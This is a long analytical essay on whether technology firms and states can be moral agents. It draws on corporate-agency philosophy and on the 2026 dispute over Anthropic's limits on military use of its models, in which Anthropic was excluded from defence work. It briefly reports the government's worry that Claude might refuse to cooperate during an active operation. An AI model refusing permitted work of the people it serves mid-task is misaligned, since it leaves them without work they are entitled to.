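# Whether large technology firms and states can be moral actors, and what that means for control of frontier AI

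## What it means to call a firm or a state a moral actor

People call a firm greedy or credit a government with keeping its word, much as they blame and praise each other. Philosophers, lawyers and historians disagree about whether such judgements can be literally true of an organization. A moral agent is something that can understand moral reasons, act on them, and rightly be blamed when it does not. A moral actor is an institution that is a moral agent and does sometimes act on moral reasons against its own interest. Many observers doubt that large technology firms and states are moral actors. On their view, the interest-and-power view, firms and states act mainly to gain or keep money, position and security, and abandon their stated principles when these are at risk. The question has become more pressing as a small number of companies build AI systems that governments want for intelligence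 work and war.

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow two uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". Within days OpenAI signed a contract containing the disputed words. Yet OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argued that it could protect these limits better than Anthropic's earlier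 contract had by running the models only in the cloud, under its own safety software and with its own security-cleared staff involved. The two firms thus announced nearly the same principles but disagreed publicly about what was needed to uphold them.

Amodei wrote "we", and it is not obvious whose conscience he meant. It might be his own, one that the company's leaders happened to share, or one that belongs to the company itself. Business ethicists have argued for decades about whether a company can have a conscience of its own. WVU Law's *Literature review can a corporation have a conscience* (2013) discusses a 1982 Harvard Business Review article on the question by Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews. A teaching outline of the article, *Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews "Can a Corporation have a Conscience?"*, describes the case of Weston, chief executive of the Southern Steel Corporation.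 As a private citizen, Weston worked for black housing and education and for the desegregation of an all-white police force. His company removed barriers to equal job opportunity inside its plants, but he refused to use its economic power to press banks, suppliers and local government on civil rights. Goodpaster and Matthews thought this double standard was a mistake.

In *Times of Insight*, Goodpaster (2022) calls the method behind that verdict the Principle of Moral Projection. The method is to work out what responsibility involves in a single person and then look for what would correspond to it in an institution. He names two early sceptics. John Ladd doubted that organizations could ever be morally analogous to persons, and the economist Milton Friedman doubted that they should be. Ladd's doubt is more basic to the present question because projection assumes the likeness he doubted.

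### Capacity, motive and reliability

Talk of a corporate conscience runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

The question of capacity is whether an organization can be a moral agent at all. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that firms and states can be agents in a thin sense because they have internal states that work as beliefs and goals, and can act on the two together. He remarks that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does. But many animals are also agents in this sense, and nobody holds them responsible. List argues that, to be responsible, an entity must also be able to judge its choices right or wrong and respond to that judgement, have the information to do so, and control what it does. Those who hold the interest-and-power view accept thin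 agency, since their usual models of firms and states as rational players depend on it, but they doubt that firms and states have any moral capacity beyond it.

Even if an organization has the capacity to be a moral actor, there is still the question of motive, which is whether a moral reason moves it when it acts well. List argues that a company can form moral judgements through compliance departments and ethics committees, but a company might run these purely to avoid fines. Good conduct often has several sufficient explanations. Axios cited a source who described disquiet among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon, so a refusal could have served to keep valuable staff as well as to honour a principle. Goodpaster also worries that firms sometimes invoke corporate responsibility to defend what is really partisanship, and he calls such substitutes "counterfeits for conscience".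 Directors may also vote the same way for different reasons, which leaves it unclear which of those reasons, if any, was the company's. This difficulty does not arise in quite the same form for a single person.

An institution is reliable if outsiders can hold it to its stated principles, whatever its motive. The evidence for this comes from contracts, laws, inspections and the consequences of breaking its word. Someone who believes that OpenAI signed with the Pentagon for money can still ask whether its contract will hold. OpenAI says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits, and that the company could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms.

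A firm can also be sincere without being reliable. In *Can Firms Act Morally?*, a historian's account of Silicon Valley, O'Mara (2023) argues that the high-minded purposes of firms such as Hewlett-Packard, Apple and Google were more than public relations, because their founders were consciously trying to build a better kind of company. But she argues that the structure of the industry defeated much of that ambition. Stock awards gave employees a stake in profits, venture investors wanted fast growth, and special classes of shares left founders in control of business models that did harm. She concludes that reform will most likely come from regulation and popular politics outside the firm. This conclusion is about firms' reliability and is compatible with their founders' good faith.

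A recent court ruling shows that a firm can be cleared of bad motives and still be excluded as a risk. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which shuts it out of defence work. In August a district court held the action unlawful under one statute and found that Anthropic had not acted from a bad motive. In September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under another statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges did not dispute the finding about motive. They held that the second statute required only a reasonable concern about risk, and they accepted the government's worry that Anthropic's model, Claude, might refuse to cooperate during an active operation. The ruling was not unanimous, and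 Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this request in November. Neither court had to decide whether a company can have a conscience. The case also shows that "reliable" is ambiguous, because a firm that dependably keeps its own limits cannot be relied on to follow a customer's every lawful order.

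### Frontier AI, and why control of it is power

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model may count as frontier one year and not the next. A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as writing code, summarizing intelligence reports and helping to plan an operation. Few organizations can build frontier models, because training them takes enormous amounts of computing hardware and money.

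The four companies in the Pentagon talks are among the main American builders of frontier AI, but officials sometimes use "frontier" more loosely. In May 2026, the War Department announced agreements with eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies" for lawful operational use on its classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. That list mixes developers of leading models with firms better known for chips or for renting out computing capacity. These suppliers also matter for control, because a developer cannot run its model without chips and data centres.

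Whoever controls these systems gains more than one kind of power, including the use of the systems' own abilities. Amodei gives the example of surveillance. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI could assemble those records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Before such tools existed, the labour of going through the records limited what a government could do with them.

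Control also gives a supplier leverage over those who come to rely on it. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude was the only one of the four companies' models available in the military's classified systems, and that a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. The developer also keeps influence after the sale, whereas an arms manufacturer has no comparable way to stop a delivered shell from being used against a particular target. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

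The government can withhold contracts from suppliers, and it threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the name of national defence, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards. *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who wrote that it would not let "any company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". A serious argument for this position is that voters in a democracy can remove a government but not the board of a technology company. The argument is weaker where the law has fallen behind what the technology makes possible, as Amodei claimed it has on surveillance. How much weight each side's position deserves depends partly on how far that side can be trusted with the power it asks for.

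### Stated principles and the forms they take

A stated principle is an institution's public statement of what it will or will not do, whether or not the law enforces it. Google's declaration that "You can make money without doing evil", which O'Mara quotes from the company's published philosophy, is very general. Anthropic's two exceptions are more specific, so it is easier to tell whether the company has kept to them. States also have stated principles, such as a defence ministry's published rules for its own use of AI.

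A voluntary commitment is a promise to a government or the public that no law obliges the firm to keep. It is voluntary only in the legal sense. A firm may make one under heavy political pressure, or to head off a law it would like less, and breaking it may damage the firm's reputation. A clause in a signed contract is different because the other party may be able to enforce it. The reliability of the same sentence about surveillance therefore depends on whether it is a slogan on a website, a commitment to a president or a contractual duty.

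Some firms have built a purpose into their legal structure. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI and Anthropic both have this form, and SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) gives their legal names as OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic PBC. Directors who weigh the purpose honestly may still favor returns. The form legally allows them to put a principle before profit in a particular case but does not specify when they should, and the two companies gave the Pentagon different answers.

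### Why costly tests matter

A costly test is a situation in which an institution would lose money, position or safety by keeping a stated principle. An observer judging motive should look mainly at these tests, because firms with quite different motives act alike when they lose nothing by behaving well.

Keeping a promise is better evidence of a firm's motives when it requires a sacrifice. Suppose an observer thinks a certain firm is equally likely to be moved by moral reasons or by interest. If keeping a promise requires no sacrifice, either kind of firm will keep it nearly always, say 95 times in 100, so seeing it kept leaves the odds even. Now suppose keeping the promise requires a large sacrifice, and a firm moved by moral reasons would keep it 60 times in 100, while a firm moved by interest would keep it 20 times. Seeing it kept shifts the odds to three to one in favour of moral reasons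 (60 against 20), and seeing it broken shifts them to two to one in favour of interest (80 against 40). These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The result depends most on the 20, the number of times in 100 that a purely self-interested firm would refuse, and this is very hard to estimate. A refusal that loses one customer may win others or help with recruitment. If those gains would lead a self-interested firm to refuse 50 times in 100, the same refusal moves the odds only to six to five. The estimate depends on how much the firm expected to lose overall when it refused, which outsiders seldom know. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue, against its "short-term interest", by cutting off companies with links to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is the company's own, and "short-term" leaves open the possibility that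 the decision was also an investment in its standing with Washington.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but the company stood to lose more than that. When the supply chain designation arrived, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it did not affect the vast majority of them. He had a commercial reason to reassure them, and the eventual cost may be higher than he suggested. It may also be higher than the company expected when it refused, in which case the final cost would make the refusal look like stronger evidence of the company's motive than it is.

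If a government can threaten a firm's survival, almost every firm will give way, so its surrender is little evidence of whether it ever meant what it said. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a court brief in which 17 former officials argued that no company could make good on a commitment to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked invited such a designation. Surrender is good evidence, however, that the firm's principles are unreliable, since a principle that the state can force a firm to abandon gives the public little protection.

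There have been few such tests for AI. Seven episodes have left enough of a public record to compare: Google's pledge on weapons, OpenAI's promise to put its mission before profit, the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, promises to pause development, Microsoft's decision to cut off an Israeli military unit, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, and governments' own rules for military AI. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often firms or states keep their word, and these are not independent, because the same few companies appear in several of them.

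The available cases are also limited to those that became public. The Pentagon dispute did so because the two sides fell out. A firm that quietly dropped a principle in a negotiation, or kept one and lost the business, would probably have left nothing for a reporter to find, and there is no good way to estimate which happens more often. The motives of a firm or state also can't be observed directly. They have to be inferred from what people said, when they said it, what they stood to lose, and occasionally an internal document or the testimony of someone who was present. Participants have reasons to slant all of this evidence, so readers should be less confident about why an institution kept its word than about whether it did.

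## Whether an organization can be a moral agent at all

Inferring a company's motives from its conduct requires assuming that the company itself, as distinct from the people in it, has motives. Philosophers have argued about that assumption since the 1970s, and Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues report in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law* that business ethicists have reached no consensus. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit traces the puzzle back to 1246, when Pope Innocent IV called corporate bodies such as the University of Paris fabricated persons. Theologians generally took this to mean that a university only pretends to be a person, while lawyers took it to mean that human beings had made a person that had no soul to send to hell but could still be punished by a court.

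### French's argument from company decisions

The philosopher Peter French set the terms of the modern debate in a 1979 article, *The Corporation as a Moral Person*. He held that people can properly blame a company only for something the company itself intended, so he had to explain how a company could intend anything. He based his explanation on the corporation's internal decision structure, which consists of a chart showing who reports to whom and who may decide what, and a set of rules for recognizing when a decision counts as the company's.

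French's own example was Gulf Oil's decision to join a uranium cartel, but a simpler case is easier to follow. Suppose an AI company has a policy of selling its models to any customer that passes a security check. An analyst writes a report on a customer, a manager signs it, and three directors vote for the sale at a meeting. Each of these people has their own reasons, and one director may only want to please the chair. The company's organization chart shows that they hold the relevant posts, and its rules make a majority vote at a proper meeting a decision of the company. The same event can therefore be truly described both as individuals voting and as the company deciding to sell. French argued that if the decision carries out the company's established policy, the company made it for the company's reasons, whatever the directors' private reasons were. Since acting for reasons is acting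 intentionally, French concluded that the company is an intentional agent, and therefore a moral person.

On this view, even when directors vote the same way for different reasons, the company still has a reason of its own, which is the one in its policy. This may be too simple, because a firm that publishes a good principle and follows it only because doing so is profitable would count as having acted on principle. The official organization chart also may not show who really decides.

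French's last step is the weakest, because an agent can have intentions without being a moral agent, as animals show. The philosophy paper *Zombies Incorporated* notes that French eventually gave up the original version of his view, and that he and others came to treat moral agency and moral personhood as separate.

### When a board's view differs from its directors' views

French's account leaves open the possibility that "the company decided" is only shorthand for "most of the directors decided". Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that it cannot always be shorthand. They rely on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma, which generalizes an older puzzle about courts with several judges.

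Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a model to a customer. Company policy is to release it if the model is safe and the customer can be trusted, and otherwise to hold it back. Each director applies the policy correctly to her own opinions.

| | Is the model safe? | Can the customer be trusted? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
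| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

The board has contradicted itself, even though each director has been consistent. The majority voted that the model is safe, that the customer can be trusted, and that the company should not release the model, but the board's own policy requires release when the first two are true. If the customer asked why the company had refused, it could not give a coherent answer.

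A different voting rule would not solve the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining individual judgements can meet four conditions at once when the questions are linked in this way. The rule must work for any consistent set of opinions members might hold. It must give every member equal weight. It must settle each question only by what members think about that question, and in the same way for every question. The group judgements it produces must be complete and consistent. Majority voting meets the first three conditions but fails the last.

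The board could vote on the two conditions and accept what follows from them, in which case the company releases the model even though two of the three directors oppose it. Or it could let the vote against release stand and revise a condition to fit, perhaps by recording that the customer can't be trusted, which only Director B believes. Pettit describes a procedure in which members check each new vote against what they have already endorsed and look for a compromise when the two conflict. Either way, if the company's judgements end up consistent, at least one of them is a judgement that most directors reject.

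Suppose the policy also requires the sale to be lawful, and each director doubts a different one of the three conditions. Each condition then passes by two votes to one. If the board has bound itself to decide condition by condition, it will release the model even though all three directors oppose release. List remarks that when a group acts on a view that no member holds, it may be implausible to blame the members for it.

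List and Pettit infer that a consistent organization has to form judgements that are not simply its members' majority views. They call an organization that does this and acts on the results a group agent, meaning that it has beliefs, aims and decisions of its own that cannot be inferred from its members one by one. This doesn't require an extra mind, because the members' opinions and the procedures they follow together determine the organization's view, even though polling the members on each question separately would not reveal it.

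How much this proves is open to dispute. A simple program that counted votes condition by condition would also produce verdicts that no voter held, and nobody would credit it with a mind. Pettit answers that a group agent needs more than a mechanical rule, because its members have to notice inconsistencies and find ways to correct them. But the same reasoning excludes some organizations. Pettit concedes that a body with a single dictatorial spokesperson relies on that person's mind and has none of its own. Special classes of shares have left the founders of some technology firms in control, as O'Mara described. The more a founder decides alone, the weaker the case that the firm has a conscience separate from the founder's.

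List also has an argument that doesn't depend on voting. Economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without assuming they have goals and beliefs. Scientists generally accept that something is real if their best explanations need it, as they do with gravity, so there is a provisional case that group agents are real. Some economists and lawyers reply that a company is only a web of contracts, like a market, and a market doesn't literally think. Pettit calls this a bad inference. Trees and animals are both made of cells, but the fact that trees aren't agents doesn't show that animals aren't. Companies, unlike markets, have a structure for making decisions.

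### From agency to responsibility

List adapted his conditions for responsibility from the three in his book with Pettit: facing a morally significant choice, being able to judge the options, and having control over which one to take.

A board deciding whether to release a dangerous model faces a morally significant choice. It can also judge the options, since directors who can vote on whether a model is safe can also vote on whether releasing it would be wrong. It is harder to show that the company controls the outcome, because employees carry out everything it does. List and Pettit compare this to a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule breaks the glass at its weak point, but the water's temperature made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Similarly, one employee releases the model, but the company has arranged matters so that a colleague would have released it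 if she hadn't. The comparison shows that a company and an employee can both contribute to the same act. It doesn't by itself show that the company is to blame, since the water's temperature contributes to the crack without being morally responsible for it. The case for corporate responsibility therefore still rests heavily on the company's capacity to judge.

Pettit later approached that capacity through language. He argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable" agents. A conversable agent can use words to make up its mind and to commit itself, and others can hold it to what it says. Someone who merely reports his state of mind ("I seem to be inclined to come") can later say that he misread himself. Someone who declares "I intend to come" gives up that excuse, though he can still say that he changed his mind. Someone who promises to come gives up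 both excuses. People make these commitments because they are more believable when they have more to lose by going back on their word.

Companies do the same through the officers they authorize to speak for them. When officers sign a loan agreement, they form the company's intention by signing, so discontented shareholders cannot claim afterwards that the officers were mistaken about what the company intended. On Pettit's account, holding an agent responsible means holding it to what it has said and to common expectations it has not disowned, such as that it will not deceive people. He allows excuses, including unavoidable ignorance and threats so severe that keeping its word would have been heroic. The excuse of severe threats matters for a firm facing a government that could ruin it.

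Pettit also considers whether a company could plead incapacity. If it claimed it could not tell right from wrong, it would need the concepts of right and wrong to say so, so the plea would defeat itself. If it claimed instead that it knew what was right but could not make its staff do it, the plea might excuse a first or second failure but not later ones, because a company that can set up the necessary controls has no excuse for lacking them.

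Pettit's argument fits a company's stated principles well. When a company publishes a limit on the use of its models, it invites others to rely on that limit and owes them an explanation if it abandons it. But Pettit sets aside, "for the sake of simplicity", speakers who mask their intentions, though he grants that they matter in the corporate case. Those who hold the interest-and-power view think companies normally mask their intentions. A company can also use moral words competently without the judgements behind them affecting what it does. Pettit's argument therefore gives more support to the claim that a company can owe others an account of itself than to the claim that moral reasons ever move it.

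### Objections that begin with the members

Manuel Velasquez, a business ethicist, argued in 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do. On his view, people are responsible for the acts they originate, meaning those they intend and carry out by moving their own bodies. A company has no body, so when it acts, human beings have formed the intentions and made the movements, and any moral responsibility belongs to them.

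List replies that contributing to a group's action doesn't automatically make it one's own. A member shares responsibility if she knowingly and willingly carried out the action, authorized it (as a director or owner, for example), or designed the organization that produced it. The members' combined responsibility may still fall well short of the harm. The standard example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy at every level, but the courts found no individual whose responsibility seemed to match the disaster. Writers on group agency call this shortfall a responsibility gap, and many would close it by blaming the company.

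Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the idea of a shortfall of blame. They argue that a terrible event doesn't come with a fixed amount of blame that somebody has to bear, and that people can be wrong to expect one. They also answer Pettit's warning that, if companies escaped blame, people would incorporate to do harm with impunity. They point out that anyone who set up a company for that purpose would be guilty of doing so.

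Their criticism of the shortfall argument seems right, and List agrees that a gap in responsibility cannot show that a company is capable of bearing it. Their answer on incentives is more limited, because it deals with founders who mean harm, and nobody designed the ferry company to drown its passengers. Pettit points out that people inside such a firm often have fair excuses, such as not being told what their work would lead to, following established practice, or fearing for their jobs. He would still blame any individual without such an excuse, along with the company. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that if the members who brought about an act are responsible for it, the company is excused. The two sides therefore disagree even when everyone knows who did what.

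The philosopher Alan Strudler makes the narrower objection that the arguments for group agency support at most the agency of small groups inside a firm. The example of the three directors makes this plausible, because they deliberated, found an inconsistency and repaired it while thousands of employees took no part. Perhaps the board is a group agent and the company is merely what it controls. A defender of corporate agency can reply, following Pettit, that the other members commit themselves to act on what the authorized officers decide, and that several committees can share the work of deciding and correcting. This reply works best for a company whose engineers, lawyers and managers can send a decision back. Where the staff simply obey, Strudler's description seems more accurate.

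David Rönnegard's *How Autonomy Alone Debunks Corporate Moral Agency* (2013) argues that even if a company could have intentions, it would lack the autonomy needed for moral agency, because all its intentions would come from its members rather than from its own choice. Pettit says in a footnote that Rönnegard and Velasquez have substantive arguments he cannot take up there, but part of his chapter bears on this one. He denies that responsibility requires a will outside the ordinary chain of causes. He thinks it is enough to be reliably disposed to respond to moral considerations, and a person's disposition to do so also has a history in upbringing and culture. Rönnegard could answer that an adult has grown independent of her parents, whereas a company never becomes independent of its members. The seriousness of the objection depends on whether autonomy means having a source of decisions separate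 from one's parts. Human beings don't have that either, though their parts are not people who can be blamed.

### A company that feels nothing

*Zombies Incorporated* takes its title from the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. The paper argues that we owe an important kind of moral concern to anything with the kind of mind human beings have, that we do not owe companies this concern, and that companies therefore do not have that kind of mind. Another philosopher, John Hasnas, raises a sharper version of the worry. He argues that if Pettit is right about corporate agents, and everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a say in them, then companies ought to have the vote. Hasnas leaves open whether to accept this result or to treat it as a refutation.

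According to the paper, this is because companies have no experiences and so only mimic ordinary agency. A few philosophers allow that a company might be conscious, though most writers on the subject doubt it. The usual defence of corporate moral agency is to separate duties from rights. Jon Garthoff, whose argument Mansell and colleagues summarize, holds that an infant has rights because it can feel pain, but has no duties. In his view, a company has duties because it can deliberate and regulate its conduct, but it lacks moral standing of its own because it feels nothing.

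Garthoff's distinction shows how a company could be responsible without having a claim to our sympathy. It does not address the worry that blame seems to be partly an attempt to make a wrongdoer feel guilt, which a company may be unable to feel. Some philosophers answer that a company can have working equivalents of such feelings. An internal inquiry that leads to an apology, compensation and new rules does much of what remorse does in a person. Whether that is enough depends on whether remorse matters for how it feels or for what it changes, and there is no agreed way to settle that. *Zombies Incorporated* still favours blaming companies in a limited way, partly as a bluff, because treating them as responsible may make them behave better.

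### An agent built for one end

A simple agent does not respond to moral reasons. Pettit imagines a six-inch robot on a table that finds bottles lying on their sides and sets them upright. It has a goal and acts on what it detects, but it responds to nothing unrelated to that goal. Some critics think a company is a more elaborate version of this robot. They argue that because a company is built to make money, it can register harm to other people only as a cost or a risk to its profits. Ladd had doubts of this kind about organizations, and Friedman thought managers should concentrate on profit anyway.

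The analogy fits some firms better than others. The robot cannot ask whether righting bottles is a good idea, but directors can question their company's purpose, and a public benefit corporation has a second purpose in its charter. Competition is a more serious difficulty than design. If firms that give up profit for moral reasons lose their investors or their market, the surviving firms will be those that kept it, however free their directors were to choose. That would make moral conduct by companies rare but not impossible, and the objection is about whether it is possible.

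### Companies that disable their own judgement

Companies can alter their own moral capacities, which people can do only within narrow limits. *Dealing with corporations' ability to undermine their own moral capacity*, a graduate applicant's essay, divides moral capacity into three abilities: to know the effects of one's actions, to reason about whether they are right, and to act on that reasoning. A company gets these abilities from its research teams, reporting lines and ethics committees, and it can close any of them. The essay argues that if courts and the public punish a company more harshly when it knew about a harm, the company gains by not finding out. For example, Instagram's internal research on teenagers' mental health became evidence against it, so a self-interested company might decide to stop such research. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to stop testing its models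 for dangerous capabilities.

The essay is a student's argument and offers no evidence of how often firms do this, but professional philosophers have found related problems. Mansell and colleagues report Garrath Williams's point that if responsibility rises and falls with ability, a company with second-rate executives in a badly regulated industry is less to blame for its misdeeds than a well-run one. The student's essay also discusses Niels de Haan, who argued in 2023 that if a company damages its own moral capacity, others may later hold it responsible for that damage. Until someone restores that capacity, he argued, they should treat the company as an object of policy, like any other hazard. Pettit's answer to a company that says it cannot control its staff suggests a stricter view, that a company able to rebuild its ethics committee has no excuse for not having one.

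Other remedies don't depend on the company's conscience. The essay proposes sanctions for harm whether or not the company knew about it, with an additional penalty for letting its moral capacity decay, so that a company no longer benefits from ignorance. List would have regulators license powerful organizations for high-stakes work only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible. He would require the same of autonomous AI systems, with a human or corporate representative taking on the liability where a system falls short. Both proposals treat moral agency as something an organization can have more or less of, and that the law can require it to maintain. The essay concedes that a company might keep an ethics committee just for show, and claims only that the sanctions would remove a reason to abolish it.

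### States

Much of this reasoning applies to any body with procedures for making decisions. Pettit includes states, and cites the United States as a group that corrects itself on a large scale. Both houses of Congress and the president normally have to agree on a law, and the Supreme Court can strike it down if it conflicts with the constitution.

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, set out conditions for an "institutional moral agent" in 2001. Such an agent must have an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities, a structure for making decisions, continuity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states meet these conditions. Their debts and treaties, for example, stay in force after citizens die and governments fall. Erskine also considered what she called quasi-states, which other countries recognize as sovereign but whose institutions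 barely function. She argued that outsiders cannot expect the same of them, because on her account a state's duties depend on its abilities rather than its legal status.

Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, defended a different claim in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004). Scholars routinely write that states want and fear things, and many regard this as a useful fiction. Wendt argued that states really are persons in the sense that they have intentions, and he explored more tentatively whether they might have a collective consciousness. His subject was psychology more than morality. A state could be a person in his sense while pursuing only its own security, which is roughly how political realists describe states. Erskine gives more direct support than Wendt to the idea that a state can be a moral agent.

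A state, unlike a company, has no owners to earn a return for, so the objection about single-purpose agents has less force against it. But the absence of owners also makes a state harder to punish fairly. Shareholders chose to invest and can sell, whereas most citizens belong to their state by birth, and many opposed the policy that others want to punish. Bhargava and Velasquez list harm to innocent people among the standard objections to holding companies responsible, and this objection is more serious for states.

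A state also claims authority over its citizens. An employee who objects to a company's orders can usually resign, but a citizen cannot so easily leave the state's jurisdiction. The state also decides what the law permits, so it may be able to change an inconvenient limit on itself instead of breaking it. List's licensing proposal has no obvious counterpart for states, because the regulator that would issue the licence belongs to the state. Independent courts can do some of the regulator's work, but their independence also makes it harder to treat the state as a single agent. For example, in the dispute over Anthropic's exclusion from defence work, one part of the US government imposed a penalty and another found it partly unlawful.

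A court can wind up a company or revoke its permits, but a state is hard to dissolve and usually outlasts even a government that has behaved terribly. That permanence makes it reasonable to hold a state to promises that earlier leaders made. Elections complicate this, because they exist partly to let voters change what the state does. In Pettit's terms, a democracy has a regular and legitimate procedure for changing its mind. Unless a government has put a promise about AI into a statute or treaty, its successor can usually drop it and give no reason except that the voters chose someone else.

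## The argument that firms and states act on interest and power

Someone can accept that a company can judge its own conduct and still expect it to pursue profit. Defenders of the interest-and-power view give several reasons for expecting this. It matters which reason is right, because a remedy for one cause of bad conduct may do nothing about another.

### Managers as agents of the owners

In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and must run the company as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the company's interest requires is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or staff. Friedman compared this to levying a tax and deciding how to use the proceeds, which he thought was a job for elected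 governments. He also doubted that executives would know how to cure inflation or poverty just because they could run a company.

This argument is about what executives ought to do, so it cannot show that firms act only on interest. It rests on a moral duty to the people whose money is at stake, and it would be pointless if executives never put a principle before profit. It may help explain why many firms do act only on interest, since a director who accepts it will see giving up profit for a principle as a breach of trust.

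Friedman also made exceptions that matter for AI companies. He accepted that owners could set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and that its manager should then serve that purpose. Investors in a public benefit corporation accept its stated purpose besides profit when they buy shares, so directors don't betray them by giving that purpose some weight. Friedman also didn't object to a proprietor spending his own money on a cause. A founder who holds most of the votes but few of the shares can't claim that exception, because most of the money is other people's.

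### Organizations that register only their goals

Friedman thought executives should not follow their private consciences at the company's expense. Ladd, also writing in 1970, went further and argued that they could not do so in their official roles. In his account, a formal organization, such as a company, an army or a ministry, has set goals, and a decision counts as the organization's own only if officials make it to serve those goals. Moral considerations can enter only as facts that affect the goals, such as the risk of a lawsuit. Ladd thought this clash between organizational standards and ordinary morality was one source of people's alienation in industrial society.

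*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that writing moral considerations into a company's goals, as the charter of a public benefit corporation does, would not make the company a moral agent. The paper compares such a company to a robot programmed to follow moral rules, which it says would not be a moral agent because it would not be regulating its own conduct. This comparison, like the one with Pettit's bottle-righting robot, is weaker where directors can rewrite the rules. Even if the paper is right about moral agency, outsiders might be content with a company that reliably followed good rules it had not chosen.

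### Selection by competition

Friedman also describes how competition can make firms act in their own interest even if every executive is decent. Shareholders can dismiss an executive who gives up profit for a principle, and if they don't, the share price may fall until new owners take over and dismiss the executive themselves. Customers and employees can leave for less scrupulous rivals. He describes the same pressure on trade union leaders, who face wildcat strikes and challengers for their jobs if they ask members to accept lower wages for the public good.

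A popular reply is that good conduct pays, so competition will reward it. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* repeats the philosopher John Corvino's objection that this reply fails when doing right costs money, which is when people most need business ethics.

Selection explains less when competition is weaker. O'Mara quotes the investor Peter Thiel's remark that "Monopolists can afford to think about things other than making money". A very profitable firm can lose money on a principle for years and survive. Frontier AI developers may have less room for principles than their small number might suggest, because they depend on outside capital, and investors who expect a return can take their money to a rival. Selection may therefore affect these firms through their funding before it affects them through their customers.

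### How technology firms pay, raise money and govern themselves

The pressures that O'Mara describes are more specific to technology. Stock awards make employees part-owners, so an engineer who campaigns against a lucrative contract is acting against her own financial interest. O'Mara thinks this held back activism among office staff until recently, and even after the Alphabet Workers Union was founded in 2021, activists remained a small minority. Blue-collar workers and contractors, who receive no shares, have also organized, but large firms have spent heavily to resist them. Venture capital investors also press firms to grow quickly. Venture-backed deals in American firms totaled $335 billion in 2021, and $250 billion of that came from investors outside the usual sources who had similarly high expectations of growth.

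Founder control protects executives from the pressure that Friedman described. When Google went public in 2004, its founders defended their special voting shares as a way of preserving the company's character. O'Mara grants that such arrangements give leaders excellent opportunities to act morally, but she faults these leaders for a narrow idea of doing good more than for greed. In early 2022, during the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, the heads of Facebook and Google left geopolitics to deputies and concentrated on new products, which they regarded as their most important contribution to the world. If founder-controlled firms abandon their principles as readily as other firms do, fear of dismissal by shareholders cannot be the main reason firms abandon them.

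### States that are selfish and states that are afraid

People who call states self-interested may mean that states are selfish, or that they have to be because no common authority governs them. These claims have different consequences, and writers usually called political realists disagree about them.

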